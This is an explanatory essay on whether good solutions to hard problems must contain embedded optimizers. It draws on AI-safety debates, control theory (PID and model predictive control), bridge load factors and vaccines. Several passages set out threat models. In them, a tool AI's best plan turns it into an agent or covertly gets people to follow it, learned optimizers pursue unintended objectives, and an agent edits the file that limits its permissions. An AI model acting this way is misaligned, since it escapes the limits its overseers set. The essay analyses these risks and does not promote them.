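# The human engineering record as evidence against solutions that contain optimizers

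## The claim that hard problems need optimizers, and the reply from engineering

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have long disagreed about what good solutions to hard problems look like. Several writers argue that the best plan for curing a disease or building a base on the Moon will usually include a system that pursues a goal by itself, choosing its actions as circumstances change. If they are right, forbidding an AI to act helps only a little, because an AI that only wrote plans for people to read would still include such systems in its plans.

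One reply to this claim comes from the history of engineering. Bridges contain no optimizers, and neither do accounting programs that follow fixed instructions. Devices that must respond to their surroundings are more often simple controllers, like thermostats, than planners. Engineers also have reason to build this way, because a part that chooses its own actions is expensive to test and hard to trust. No single author has stated this reply in full. Parts of it appear in forum comments, a technical report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler and engineering practice itself, so any version in numbered premises is a reconstruction.

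### Terms

Much of the dispute turns on where the optimizing happens, and when.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | A system that compares possible actions or designs against an objective and selects those that score best | A route planner that scores several routes by driving time and displays the fastest |
| Embedded optimizer | An optimizer that forms part of the deployed solution and goes on choosing actions after its designers have finished | A self-driving taxi that picks its own maneuvers in traffic |
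| Fixed artifact | A made thing whose responses its makers settled before anyone put it to use | A footbridge |
| Bounded controller | A device that adjusts a few chosen variables within set limits to keep a measured quantity near a target | A thermostat |
| Design-time search | Optimization that ends before deployment, when the makers freeze the result | A bakery that tries fifty versions of a biscuit and then keeps to the best recipe |
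| Run-time search | Optimization that the deployed system carries out while it operates | A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move |

A footbridge can result from an enormous search by engineers and their software during design and still contain no optimizer. Someone who makes the engineering reply can therefore accept that optimization produces good solutions, and deny only that the product must contain the optimizer. Borderline cases are common, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that adapts to the furniture, and classifying them requires more careful tests than these definitions provide.

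### The claim

The claim that hard problems need optimizers developed in response to a proposal for safe AI. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a "tool", as Google Maps does. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the calculation to a person, who can use or discard it.

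The case against relying on this separation comes from several hands. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. In a hard, open-ended problem nobody can list the relevant situations and useful actions in advance, so a complete plan written beforehand would be impossibly large.
2. A system that selects actions for their consequences is a compact way of coping with all those situations.
3. A search for the best solution will therefore tend to return one that contains such a system, even if the searcher has no goals of its own.
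4. Most systems of this type would pursue their goals in ways that harm people, because human values take far more information to specify than goal pursuit does.
5. People will adopt these solutions anyway, because they outcompete solutions that keep a human in charge of every action.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a short version of the third premise in *Tools want to become agents*. In his example, someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the money, energy and social influence they have. The best plan uses their resources most effectively, and they also own the AI, which is an exceptionally effective resource. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by copying the AI's software into another design, or by arranging for people to consult the tool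 constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect. A commenter defending the argument conceded that the real question was how far a toy example applies to actual situations.

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argues that the danger lies in the space of possible plans, before anyone chooses or carries one out. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most would fail. Wentworth holds that most of the plans that work involve goal-pursuing systems that gather resources, since resources help with nearly everything, and that people would object to most ways of gathering them. An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, would draw its answers from the same list. Reading its proposals carefully helps less than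 one might hope, because the bad plans exponentially outnumber the good ones.

One commenter objected that "most" means nothing in an infinite space of plans until someone picks a way of measuring the space. Another showed how much depends on the channel through which a solution reaches the world. If the solution must be a chemical mixture that a doctor injects, the space includes swarms of power-seeking nanorobots, but these need so many coordinated parts that they probably take up a far smaller share of it than genuine drugs do. If the solution is a program to run on a server, it must gain some influence over the world to treat the patient's tumor at all, and gaining more is a short further step. Engineers mostly ask for solutions that resemble the injected mixture, such as a shape, a compound or a circuit.

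Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best support for the first premise, in a comment on the same dialogue. A biologist who tried to write out a research program in advance would need a branch for every possible result. With ten possible results per experiment, twenty successive experiments give 10^20 branches, and the biologist would have to work out what the hypothetical results in each one would imply. A reasoner compresses this plan into an instruction to do some science and interpret the actual results. Soares therefore argues that an oracle given a hard enough task can only fail to find a plan, run out of computing resources, return a plan that includes a reasoner running in real time, or request live observations and return one action at a time. In the last two cases, the solution again includes an optimizer.

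In the discussion that followed, commenters considered whether an AI could write a book of instructions that lets a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. One commenter looked for an opening in which the opponent's replies are as predictable as possible, and took their frequencies from a database of games: 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. Multiplied together, these give about a 20% chance that the opponent makes all six predicted replies, so the book has probably failed after six of the thirty or so moves in a typical game. A participant who had thought such a book possible gave up on the approach. Soares did not extend the point to every hard problem. He thought it plausible that a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer with no real-time reasoner in the plan.

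In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that a solution can contain an agent even when the system proposing it has no wants, memory or plans. In Veedrac's thought experiment, a user asks a text-predicting model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that prompts the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. To produce this answer, the model needed only to take into account that models can write working programs. If the user runs the program, copies of it rewrite and coordinate one another until the whole behaves as an agent. Veedrac concedes that the user can read the program and decline to run it, which would be much harder if an intelligent agent were working to get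 it run.

Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, adds an argument from competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic part rests on Amdahl's law. If a human takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed, while a rival without an overseer doesn't face that limit. Human-computer chess teams came to rely less on the human over time. Grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games.

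Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what data to gather and how long to compute will learn more from the same effort. A further argument, which is nearly a proof, is that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and behave as a tool. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help. In engineering, that condition accounts for much of the work, because somebody has to establish that the agent has learned this.

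### Where the argument starts to work

Chess programs search at run time and beat every human player, yet they have never tried to seize anything. In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned this into a test, which is to replace "cure cancer" throughout the text with some other task and see whether the argument still holds. His tasks, in order, are winning a game against a grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in every version, but it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and, Ngo guessed, fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy.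 It remains to be explained what makes the argument begin to hold somewhere among the tasks in between.

One commenter answered that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Running a company is both hard and entangled, while proving the Riemann hypothesis is only hard. Ngo replied that this gives no reason to draw the line at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Others said that a sufficiently powerful agent would misbehave even when its task was chess, for instance by gathering computing power or drugging its opponent. Ngo agreed but thought this was beside the point, because he was asking how much agency the *first* AI able to do a task would need. He suspected it would need less than humans have, because evolution shaped people strongly for agency and only poorly for abstract thought.

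A commenter accepted that nobody knows how hard a problem must be before it needs an optimizer, but proposed one case as safely above that threshold, a company that must make money from a real product in an established, competitive industry. To the commenter, the step from outwitting competitors to outwitting people in general did not seem large.

The most useful answer concerned specification. The designers of a chess program can describe every legal move and state exactly what counts as winning, and the program has no access to anything else. On this view, what matters is whether people can fully state their goal within the world that the system models, and whether they can check the effects of a proposal before acting on it. A task's difficulty alone does not determine whether it meets either condition. This criterion fits Ngo's easy cases, and engineers also recognize it, because much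 of their work consists of cutting a problem down until it meets both conditions. Another commenter gave the best statement of the opposing view, which is that every plan to build an optimizer and delegate to it has a counterpart in which people directly carry out whatever the optimizer would have done. The counterpart may be far more complicated, and perhaps the "hard problems" are just those where the extra complication is very large.

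### The reply, reconstructed

Parts of the engineering reply appeared early, in the comments under Armstrong's post. One participant compared the worry to a complaint that bridges collapse in earthquakes. He said engineers deal with that by designing for every earthquake up to a size that occurs less than once in 10,000 years, then adding a 20% margin. His opponent replied that the whole problem is how, specifically, to do the same for an AI. Another commenter listed tools that have never turned into agents, including hammers, digital watches, repair manuals and compilers, but wondered whether some level of complexity would change that.

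The reconstructed argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have solved most hard problems without embedded optimizers.
2. Embedding an optimizer carries costs in understanding, testing and reliability.
3. A realistic evaluation of solutions counts those costs.
4. So high-scoring solutions need not contain an embedded optimizer.

Bridges, vaccines and software supply the main evidence for the first premise. Living organisms that people use as working parts, such as live vaccines and insects released against pests, count against it. Firms, markets and bureaucracies, which are solutions made of human optimizers, may also count against it. The second premise depends on evidence about cost from testing theory and from the certification of adaptive parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories. Field trials comparing simple rules with learned controllers, and the record of fixed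 workflows and open-ended agents in AI products, bear on both premises. The third premise is about how people score solutions, and a search that scores them differently may choose different ones. Even if all three premises are true, people may have left optimizers out only because they had no reliable ones, in which case the conclusion might not apply to future AI.

The conclusion is also only that good solutions need not contain optimizers. This answers the claim that optimizers are nearly unavoidable in good solutions, but it does not show that a particular search will avoid them.

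### Drexler's services and Soares's dilemma

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) gives the most detailed picture of advanced AI along these lines. It describes a growing collection of services, including the development of new services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. In this picture, agents are one class of product among many. Development stays separate from use, so a translation or design system does not contain the machinery that built it, and people can test a stable product at length before they release it.

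In Drexler's account of design work, one component converses with the client and another turns loose wishes into a formal specification. A core loop generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that pass are compared with rivals before being put to use. The service searches at run time, but its output is a design. Drexler applies the same approach to curing cancer. Soares had warned that an AI with that assignment might steal resources or kidnap human subjects. Drexler answers that biomedical research consists of very diverse tasks, that law and institutional rules require human oversight as part of the work, and that it is hard to imagine developers handing all of it to one generic system as a single task.

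Drexler also separates good advice from manipulation. If developers optimize an adviser for results, and ignored advice yields nothing, the adviser's score is the probability that the client follows the advice multiplied by the expected result if the client does. Manipulation raises the first factor, but it doesn't improve the score if developers count only the second. This addresses the fear that a tool would mislead its users. It doesn't address Armstrong's main point, because a plan that contains an agent might have the highest expected result even without any manipulation. Drexler accepts that safety then depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

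In a later essay on the open agency model, Drexler accepts that single agents suit narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as board games and driving. He says that building a factory or developing a drug calls for separate roles, with some models proposing plans, others criticizing them, and task-bound agents carrying out the chosen steps under budgets and schedules. His restatement of January 2026, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows. He grants that systems with persistent, unbounded goals would seek resources and resist correction, but denies that high capability requires such goals. He also sees recent practice, with its compound systems and "agentic" workflows, as moving toward his model, a claim that needs to be checked against production data.

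Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), argued that splitting a system into services either loses the heart of intelligence, so that the services cannot do what matters, or leaves one service with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Ngo had already raised a similar difficulty in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many tasks do not divide cleanly. For example, to write his commentary he had to keep a whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He added that systems trained as one piece often beat systems with parts that humans specified, and that whatever combines the services for new tasks would need broad knowledge of the world and long-range plans. Ngo also expected people to be removed from the loop for the sake of efficiency, until someone gives the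 combined system a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

Drexler responds to the charge of lost capability in the open agency essay, where he writes that division of labor does not imply division of competence, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. But this gives up whatever safety came from having weak parts, so safety has to come from bounded tasks, rival proposals and independent critics. Human institutions already rely on such arrangements, and Drexler points out in his 2026 essay that no one person understands a lunar mission, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. This is good evidence that divided work can accomplish very large things. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the members of a space agency have roughly comparable ability and can check one another, while Soares worries about a part that is more capable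 than its checkers.

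## Where a bounded controller ends and an optimizer begins

The first premise of the engineering reply is that people have solved most hard problems without embedded optimizers. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an optimizer. A bridge doesn't contain one and an AI agent that plans its own work probably does, but much of industrial control lies between the two, and the researchers who have tried to define optimization disagree about how to classify it.

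### From thermostats to predictive control

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off. A PID controller is a finer version of the same idea. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds together. If e(t) is the error at time t, meaning the target minus the measured value, the controller's output is

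u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd × de(t)/dt

where the integral runs from the moment the controller started up to the present. Engineers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd when they tune the device.

Cruise control in a car shows what each term contributes. Suppose the driver sets a speed of 100 km/h, a hill slows the car to 95, and Kp is 2% of throttle for each km/h of error. The proportional term adds 10% throttle. If the car needs exactly 10% extra to hold a steady speed on this hill, it stays at 95, because any smaller error would produce too little throttle. The integral term removes this leftover error. It grows while the car is too slow, until it supplies the whole 10%. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing, so it eases the throttle off as the car approaches 100 and reduces overshoot.

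This formula has no term for alternatives or limits. If the throttle is already fully open on a steep hill, the integral keeps growing, and the car overshoots its set speed when the road levels out. Engineers prevent this with corrections called anti-windup schemes.

Model predictive control handles limits directly, by searching. At every time step, the controller does the following:

1. It measures the current state of the system.
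2. It uses a model to predict how the state would develop over the next N steps under a given sequence of inputs.
3. It finds the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that keep every input and every predicted state within set limits.
4. It applies only the first input of that sequence.
5. At the next time step it measures again and repeats the whole calculation.

For a system with one state x and one input u, a typical cost is s·x² at the end of the horizon, plus q·x² + r·u² for every step before it. The constant q penalizes distance from the target, r penalizes effort, and s penalizes any distance left at the end. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general version with several states and inputs. There the final predicted state must also lie in a "terminal set". This condition ensures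 that the controller can still find a permissible sequence at the next step and that the system settles at its target. The controller applies only the first input of each plan and discards the rest, because a real system never follows its model exactly.

A predictive controller fits the definitions of both a bounded controller and an embedded optimizer. A count of engineering solutions needs a rule for classifying devices that fit both.

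### Tests of results and tests of structure

The simplest test says that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Daniel Filan argued against such tests in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, using an example he credits to his fellow researcher Abram Demski. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed for the purpose. We could exclude the cap by also requiring that calling the thing an optimizer be the simplest way to describe it, but this would not exclude Filan's second example, his liver. The liver is complicated and hard to describe, and without it he could not earn money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would leave him with a much higher bank balance. It still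 seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan described a case where the test fails in the opposite direction. A good Go player is thinking hard about how to win, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing the player would raise his side's chance of winning, so the test implies that he isn't optimizing to win, although he plainly is.

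Filan wanted a definition that a programmer could check by reading source code, since much of the purpose of defining optimizers is to find them before running them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) proposed such a definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning programs meet this definition, as do the learning algorithms that train neural networks, which search through possible settings of the network. Bottle caps do not, and image classifiers generally do not, even though an optimizer produced both.

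They drew the line here because training can produce a network that runs its own search, whose objective may differ from the one the programmers specified. They point to TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to search a tree of predicted states, and suggest that training alone could produce something similar. But they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that avoids his counterexamples and can be checked from a system's workings.

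*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines optimization as a property of a whole system instead of asking which part does the optimizing. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting states (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections will still find it if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Builders will replace walls that go missing overnight. A satellite knocked into a new orbit has no tendency to return to the old one, so it doesn't qualify.

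A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, but only weakly, because a barrier would stop it. With a robot programmed to bring the ball to the bottom, the combined system can also cope with barriers. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree and measures it in three ways. Robustness is the range of disturbances the system can absorb. Duality is how clearly the part that optimizes can be separated from the part being optimized, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change, such as altering a few memory cells, would send the system toward a different target just as reliably.

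The bottle cap fails Flint's test because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He considers a person earning money an optimizing system, but thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimizer within it, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* because he thought the definition based on internal search covered only half of the subject. A selection process can try any option, measure how good it is and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process follows a single path on which every action counts and affects which actions are available later. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on the distinction, illustrates selection with someone who finds the target using a device that can teleport them to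 any point in space and back.

Demski orders things by how agent-like they seem, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A chess program is a controller in its game, because it cannot take back a move, and it chooses each move by selection. He says that putting a search inside a controller like this is the best method known for building very powerful ones. But he believes things become agent-like somewhere before chess programs in the ordering. A controller with no search inside might still push the world strongly in a bad direction, though not through deception it had explicitly planned.

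Demski offers no precise definition of selection and control. The best one he considers likens selection to an offline algorithm, where only the end result matters, and control to an online algorithm, where each outcome matters as it occurs. This is close to the difference between design-time and run-time search, but Demski notes that evolution doesn't fit the definition, because it is clearly a selection process yet looks more like an online algorithm.

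Applied to six devices, the tests give these results:

| Device | Better results than without it | Internal search | Return to a target after disturbance | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes | No | Weakly, as it springs back after a gust | Neither |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, together with the heater and room | Control |
| PID controller | Yes | No | Yes, together with the machine it regulates | Control |
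| Model predictive control | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the machine it regulates | Control with selection inside |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Only together with a driver who follows its directions | Selection |
| AI agent | Yes, if it works | Depends on the design | Yes, if it recovers from obstacles | Control, often with selection inside |

Filan's complaint about the results test is that it puts everything in one class. The thermostat and the PID controller pass Flint's test but fail the test for internal search, because they reliably correct disturbances without comparing any options. A route planner on a phone in an empty parked car passes the search test but fails Flint's, because it compares many routes without moving anything toward the destination.

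The AI agent is the hardest to classify. If a program uses a language model to generate five plans, has them scored and carries out the best, the whole system searches, whatever happens inside the model. If the model produces one command after another, classifying the agent requires finding out whether the model compares alternatives internally or applies patterns learned in training, with no line of code labeled as the objective.

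### A search compiled into a table

The test for internal search is the clearest of these, but one device can pass it and another fail it even though they behave identically. Suppose a system has one rule of motion, x' = x + u, where x is the current distance from the target, u is a push between −1 and 1, and x' is the distance after the push. Each push is scored by (x + u)² + u², where lower is better, so the score counts both the remaining distance and the controller's effort.

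A predictive controller that looks one step ahead would solve this by search. At x = 1, doing nothing costs 1, and a full push of −1 also costs 1, while a push of −0.5 costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Calculus gives the answer for every x at once. The slope of the cost with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2u, which is zero at u = −x/2. Beyond x = 2 or x = −2 this push would exceed the limit, and because the cost rises steadily on either side of its minimum, the best permitted push is then the limit itself. The whole controller fits in a table:

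| Position | Best push |
|---|---|
| x below −2 | 1 |
| x from −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
| x above 2 | −1 |

For every x, a chip that stores these lines gives the same output as the search, without comparing anything. In the middle region, it is the proportional part of a PID controller with Kp equal to one half. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the searching device is an optimizer and the chip is the product of one.

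Control engineers use explicit model predictive control on real systems to replace a predictive controller's search with a finite set of simple formulas. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad et al., 2000) showed that this is possible because the control law is piecewise linear and continuous. The resulting controller keeps all the stability and performance properties of the original but only evaluates a linear function at each step. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002), by the same group, gives an algorithm for finding the formulas when the system is linear and the cost function is quadratic.

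Each region of the table corresponds to one combination of active limits, which are the limits that the best plan reaches. A single bounded input is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them at each step, so there can be up to 3^N combinations over N steps. That is 59,049 for 10 steps and about 3.5 billion for 20.

These figures are upper limits, and many combinations may never occur. If the controller in the example looks two steps ahead and adds up the costs of both, only five of the nine combinations appear, because the best plan never follows a gentle push with a full one, or a full push with a full push in the opposite direction. Continuing the calculation gives 2N + 1 regions for N steps, which is 21 rather than 59,049 at a horizon of 10. Since the controller applies only the first push, it still needs only three lines. For the two-step horizon these are −0.6x, cut off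 at 1 and −1.

More realistic systems have several states, with limits on both the states and the inputs. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Jiang, Oravec and colleagues, 2019) studies a row of vehicles linked by springs and dampers, with a controller that pushes only the last one. It reports that the number of regions in the standard method grows very quickly once the horizon reaches 10 steps or the row has more than three vehicles. Its alternative splits the problem into small parts with a table for each. This method needed 432 regions, which took up 287 kB. In exchange, the control falls short of the optimum by a provably limited amount. In the paper's simulations, the method extended to systems with hundreds of states.

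In practice, a table can contain far fewer regions than the ceiling allows. Mihai and colleagues compared ways of building complete tables for a system with four states and two inputs, at horizons from 2 to 15 steps. Two inputs give nine combinations of input limits per step, so the ceiling at 15 steps is about 206 trillion regions, before counting any limits on the states. No workstation could store that many, so the tables they built must have contained only a minute fraction of them. Mihai and colleagues still regard exponential growth as the method's main challenge. According to *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020), this growth effectively confines exact tables to problems with few decision variables and short horizons.

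When an exact table would be too large, engineers can approximate it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) trains a simpler rule to imitate a manageable number of example runs recorded from the searching controller. But an approximation may lose the exact table's guarantees. Jiang and colleagues note that one earlier neural-network version guaranteed feasibility and stability only if the network happened to reproduce the exact solution. They also note that programs that search at run time often outperform explicit tables on larger systems.

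This growth resembles that of the research plan in Soares's example of the biologist. But the table is much easier to write for the control problem, because the equations are linear and the cost function is smooth and bowl-shaped, so infinitely many nearby positions can share one formula. Biology offers no comparable guarantee that similar results call for similar next experiments. The explicit controllers show that designers can remove run-time search from some solutions without any loss, but in these cases someone has already reduced the task to a few measured numbers and a known cost function.

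A second limitation is that the table matches the search only for the problem as its designers wrote it. If a pump wears out and the engineers correct one number in the model, a searching controller uses the new number at its next step, but the engineers would have to recompute the table unless that number was already one of its inputs. In Flint's terms, the searching version is more retargetable, which makes it more convenient but also lets a small error or intrusion redirect it.

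### How the line changes the record

If internal search is what separates an optimizer from a bounded controller, embedded optimizers are already common. Jiang and colleagues refer to numerous industrial applications of predictive control, and ordinary drivers consult route planners every day. The first premise of the engineering reply would then depend on the word "most". This criterion also produces odd counts. Compiling a predictive controller into a table reclassifies it as a bounded controller without changing what it does, so the totals would depend partly on the price of memory and processors.

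The premise looks even worse under Flint's line, which would count every thermostat with its heater and room as an optimizing system. Engineers build feedback loops into almost everything that moves or heats up, so the premise would be false. But that would barely help people who claim that hard problems need optimizers. If a thermostat is enough to confirm their claim, the claim gives no reason to fear the solutions that an AI proposes.

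If "optimizer" means only an agent that chooses among many options and plans far ahead, hardly any machine built before the recent generation of AI systems qualifies. The premise that human engineers don't build optimizers into their solutions would then be very nearly true, but largely because nobody knew how to build such components.

Both sides can go wrong by changing their definition of an optimizer partway through an argument. A person who worries about AI might cite the success of predictive control as proof that good solutions contain optimizers, then draw a conclusion about power-seeking that applies only to open-ended agents. A person defending the reply might dismiss predictive controllers as "just controllers" when counting optimizers, then claim that run-time search has no record of success in industry.

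### Four properties that matter more than the label

Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. A chess program searches very hard, but its objective and search procedure don't generalize in this way. Four properties help explain the difference, and each comes in degrees. The three-line table and the search it replaces rate the same on all four, as two devices with identical behavior should.

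| Device | Breadth of the action set | Planning horizon | Change after release | Effect on its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | On or off | None | None | None |
| PID controller | One value in a range | None | None, unless it retunes itself | None |
| Model predictive control | A few values in set ranges | N steps | Usually none, though some versions update their model | Normally none |
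| Route planner | Many routes, all of them advice | One journey | New maps and traffic data, same objective | None |
| AI agent with access to a computer | Whatever its commands can do | Potentially days or longer | Varies: new notes and instructions, sometimes retraining | Possible, if it can reach the settings that restrict it |

Breadth depends more on the kinds of effect available than on the number of options. A predictive controller on a furnace might choose among infinitely many fuel flows, but the most harm it can do through that channel is to choose a bad one, which the designers can study and guard against. A route planner ranks millions of routes, but the driver can ignore all of them. An agent that can write and run programs chooses among far fewer keys than there are fuel flows, but its possible effects are much more varied.

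The planning horizon determines which preparations are worth making. A controller that looks ten seconds ahead gains nothing in its own scoring from a resource that would become useful next week. This matters for Wentworth's argument because gathering resources helps a plan only if the plan lasts long enough to use them. Even in the small example, looking two steps ahead instead of one raises the best push from half the distance to three fifths, because the controller now counts a later benefit of its early effort. A long horizon in a narrow system can still be harmless, as chess programs show.

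Test results can become outdated if a device changes after release. If a PID controller keeps the constants it had on the test bench, the test still describes the device in use, at least within the conditions the engineers tried. A device that revises its model no longer quite matches the one they tested, and this problem is acute in adaptive flight control. A system's data, model and objective can each change. New traffic reports change a route planner's data, and an updated estimate of how drivers respond to congestion would change its model, but its objective would still be to find a fast route. A change of objective is the most serious of the three, because the system may then work just as competently toward something its makers did not choose.

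Whether a system can affect its own limits depends on what its designers let it change. In the example, the rule that u must stay between −1 and 1 is part of the problem definition. The model has no variable for the limit, so no plan can include raising it, however thoroughly the controller searches. In a real plant, the size of a valve may enforce the same limit physically. But an agent with broad permissions on a computer may be able to edit the file that lists those permissions. The budgets and task boundaries in Drexler's proposals restrain an agent only as long as it cannot rewrite them or persuade someone else to.

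## How fixed artifacts solve hard problems: bridges, vaccines and software

A bridge carries decades of traffic that nobody can predict in detail, without choosing among actions, making plans or changing its own limits. Its designers decide in advance how heavy the loads could reasonably become, then make the bridge stronger than those loads require. Vaccines and software also have to cope with varying conditions, but such safety margins explain much less of their success.

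### Bridges

The bridge code of AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, uses a method called load and resistance factor design. Its basic rule is

φR ≥ Σ γᵢQᵢ

where R is the calculated strength of a part, such as a girder, and each Q is the effect of one kind of load on it. The factors γ, usually above one, exaggerate the loads. The factor φ, at most one, discounts the strength. For ordinary traffic, the 2014 edition of the code multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.25, the weight of the road surface by 1.50 and the effect of traffic, including its jolts, by 1.75. Lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University (2023) reproduce the code's table with the same factor of 1.75.

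Suppose the structure's own weight bends a girder with a moment (force multiplied by distance) of 1,000 kN·m, and the design traffic adds 800 kN·m. The girder then needs a factored strength of at least

1.25 × 1,000 + 1.75 × 800 = 1,250 + 1,400 = 2,650 kN·m

The unfactored loads total only 1,800 kN·m, so the rule requires about 47% more strength than they do. If the girder has exactly this required strength and its weight was estimated correctly, the effect of traffic could slightly more than double from its design value before the total load exceeded the strength. With a φ of 0.9, the designer could count on only nine tenths of the calculated strength, which would therefore have to be 2,944 kN·m.

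Traffic gets the larger factor because it is harder to predict. Engineers can calculate the weight of a concrete deck from the drawings, but they have to estimate the weight of the heaviest trucks of the next several decades. Caltrans (2024), California's transportation department, notes that an older method, allowable stress design, did not account for some loads varying more than others.

According to AASHTO (2010), the factors are set to achieve a reliability index of 3.5 over a design life of 75 years. The index is the average surplus of strength over load, divided by the standard deviation of that surplus. An index of 3.5 corresponds to a chance of about 2 in 10,000 that the load exceeds the strength at some point in the 75 years, or about 2.7 in a million each year. Aspire (2008), a magazine about concrete bridges, explains that the target applies to individual members. The bridge may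 survive the failure of a member, because when one girder begins to soften, the deck can pass part of its load to the neighboring girders.

The factors are partly conventional. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* calculates that the best load and resistance factors are both about 10% lower than those in the code. Lowering both would hardly change the girder in the example. The factored loads would fall to 2,385 kN·m, but φ would fall from 1 to 0.9, so the girder would still need a calculated strength of 2,650 kN·m.

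Adding a safety margin takes far less work than planning separately for every situation. A girder that can carry the heaviest combination of trucks can generally carry the lighter ones, so engineers need to examine only a few bad cases. Soares's biologist can't take this shortcut, because preparing for the most surprising experimental result does not prepare anyone for the others. Bridge designers can't rely on it either when dangers differ in kind. Extra bending strength doesn't help if a river washes away the soil under a pier, or if wind makes the deck oscillate. Designers have to think of each danger separately, because a margin against one doesn't protect against another that they missed.

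### Vaccines

An inactivated vaccine contains virus particles that the manufacturer has killed, often with a chemical. Other vaccines contain only a protein from the virus, or messenger RNA from which the recipient's cells make such a protein for a short time. None of these can reproduce or evolve. They supply an antigen, a substance the immune system recognizes, and the antigen is the same for everyone who receives a dose from the batch.

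The recipient's body does the adapting:

1. The body holds an enormous variety of B cells, each with a receptor whose shape results from a random shuffling of gene segments.
2. A few of these cells happen to bind the antigen. With help from other immune cells, called T cells, they multiply while the rest do not. Immunologists call this clonal selection.
3. In the lymph nodes, the genes for the receptors mutate quickly as the selected cells divide, so some descendants bind the antigen more tightly than others.
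4. Cells that bind more tightly pick up more antigen and get more help from T cells, so more of them survive. Repeated rounds of mutation and selection, known as affinity maturation, produce much better antibodies than the first ones.
5. Some of the resulting cells release antibodies. Others remain as memory cells, which can multiply quickly if the real virus arrives.

This process runs for weeks after the injection, trying many variants and keeping those that bind best. It resembles what Demski calls selection, though it may not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since no part of the body stores an explicit objective. Vaccines are therefore a mixed example for the engineering reply. Their designers did not have to build an optimizer, but only because the recipient already had one. The same dose does little for a patient whose immune system cannot carry out the search.

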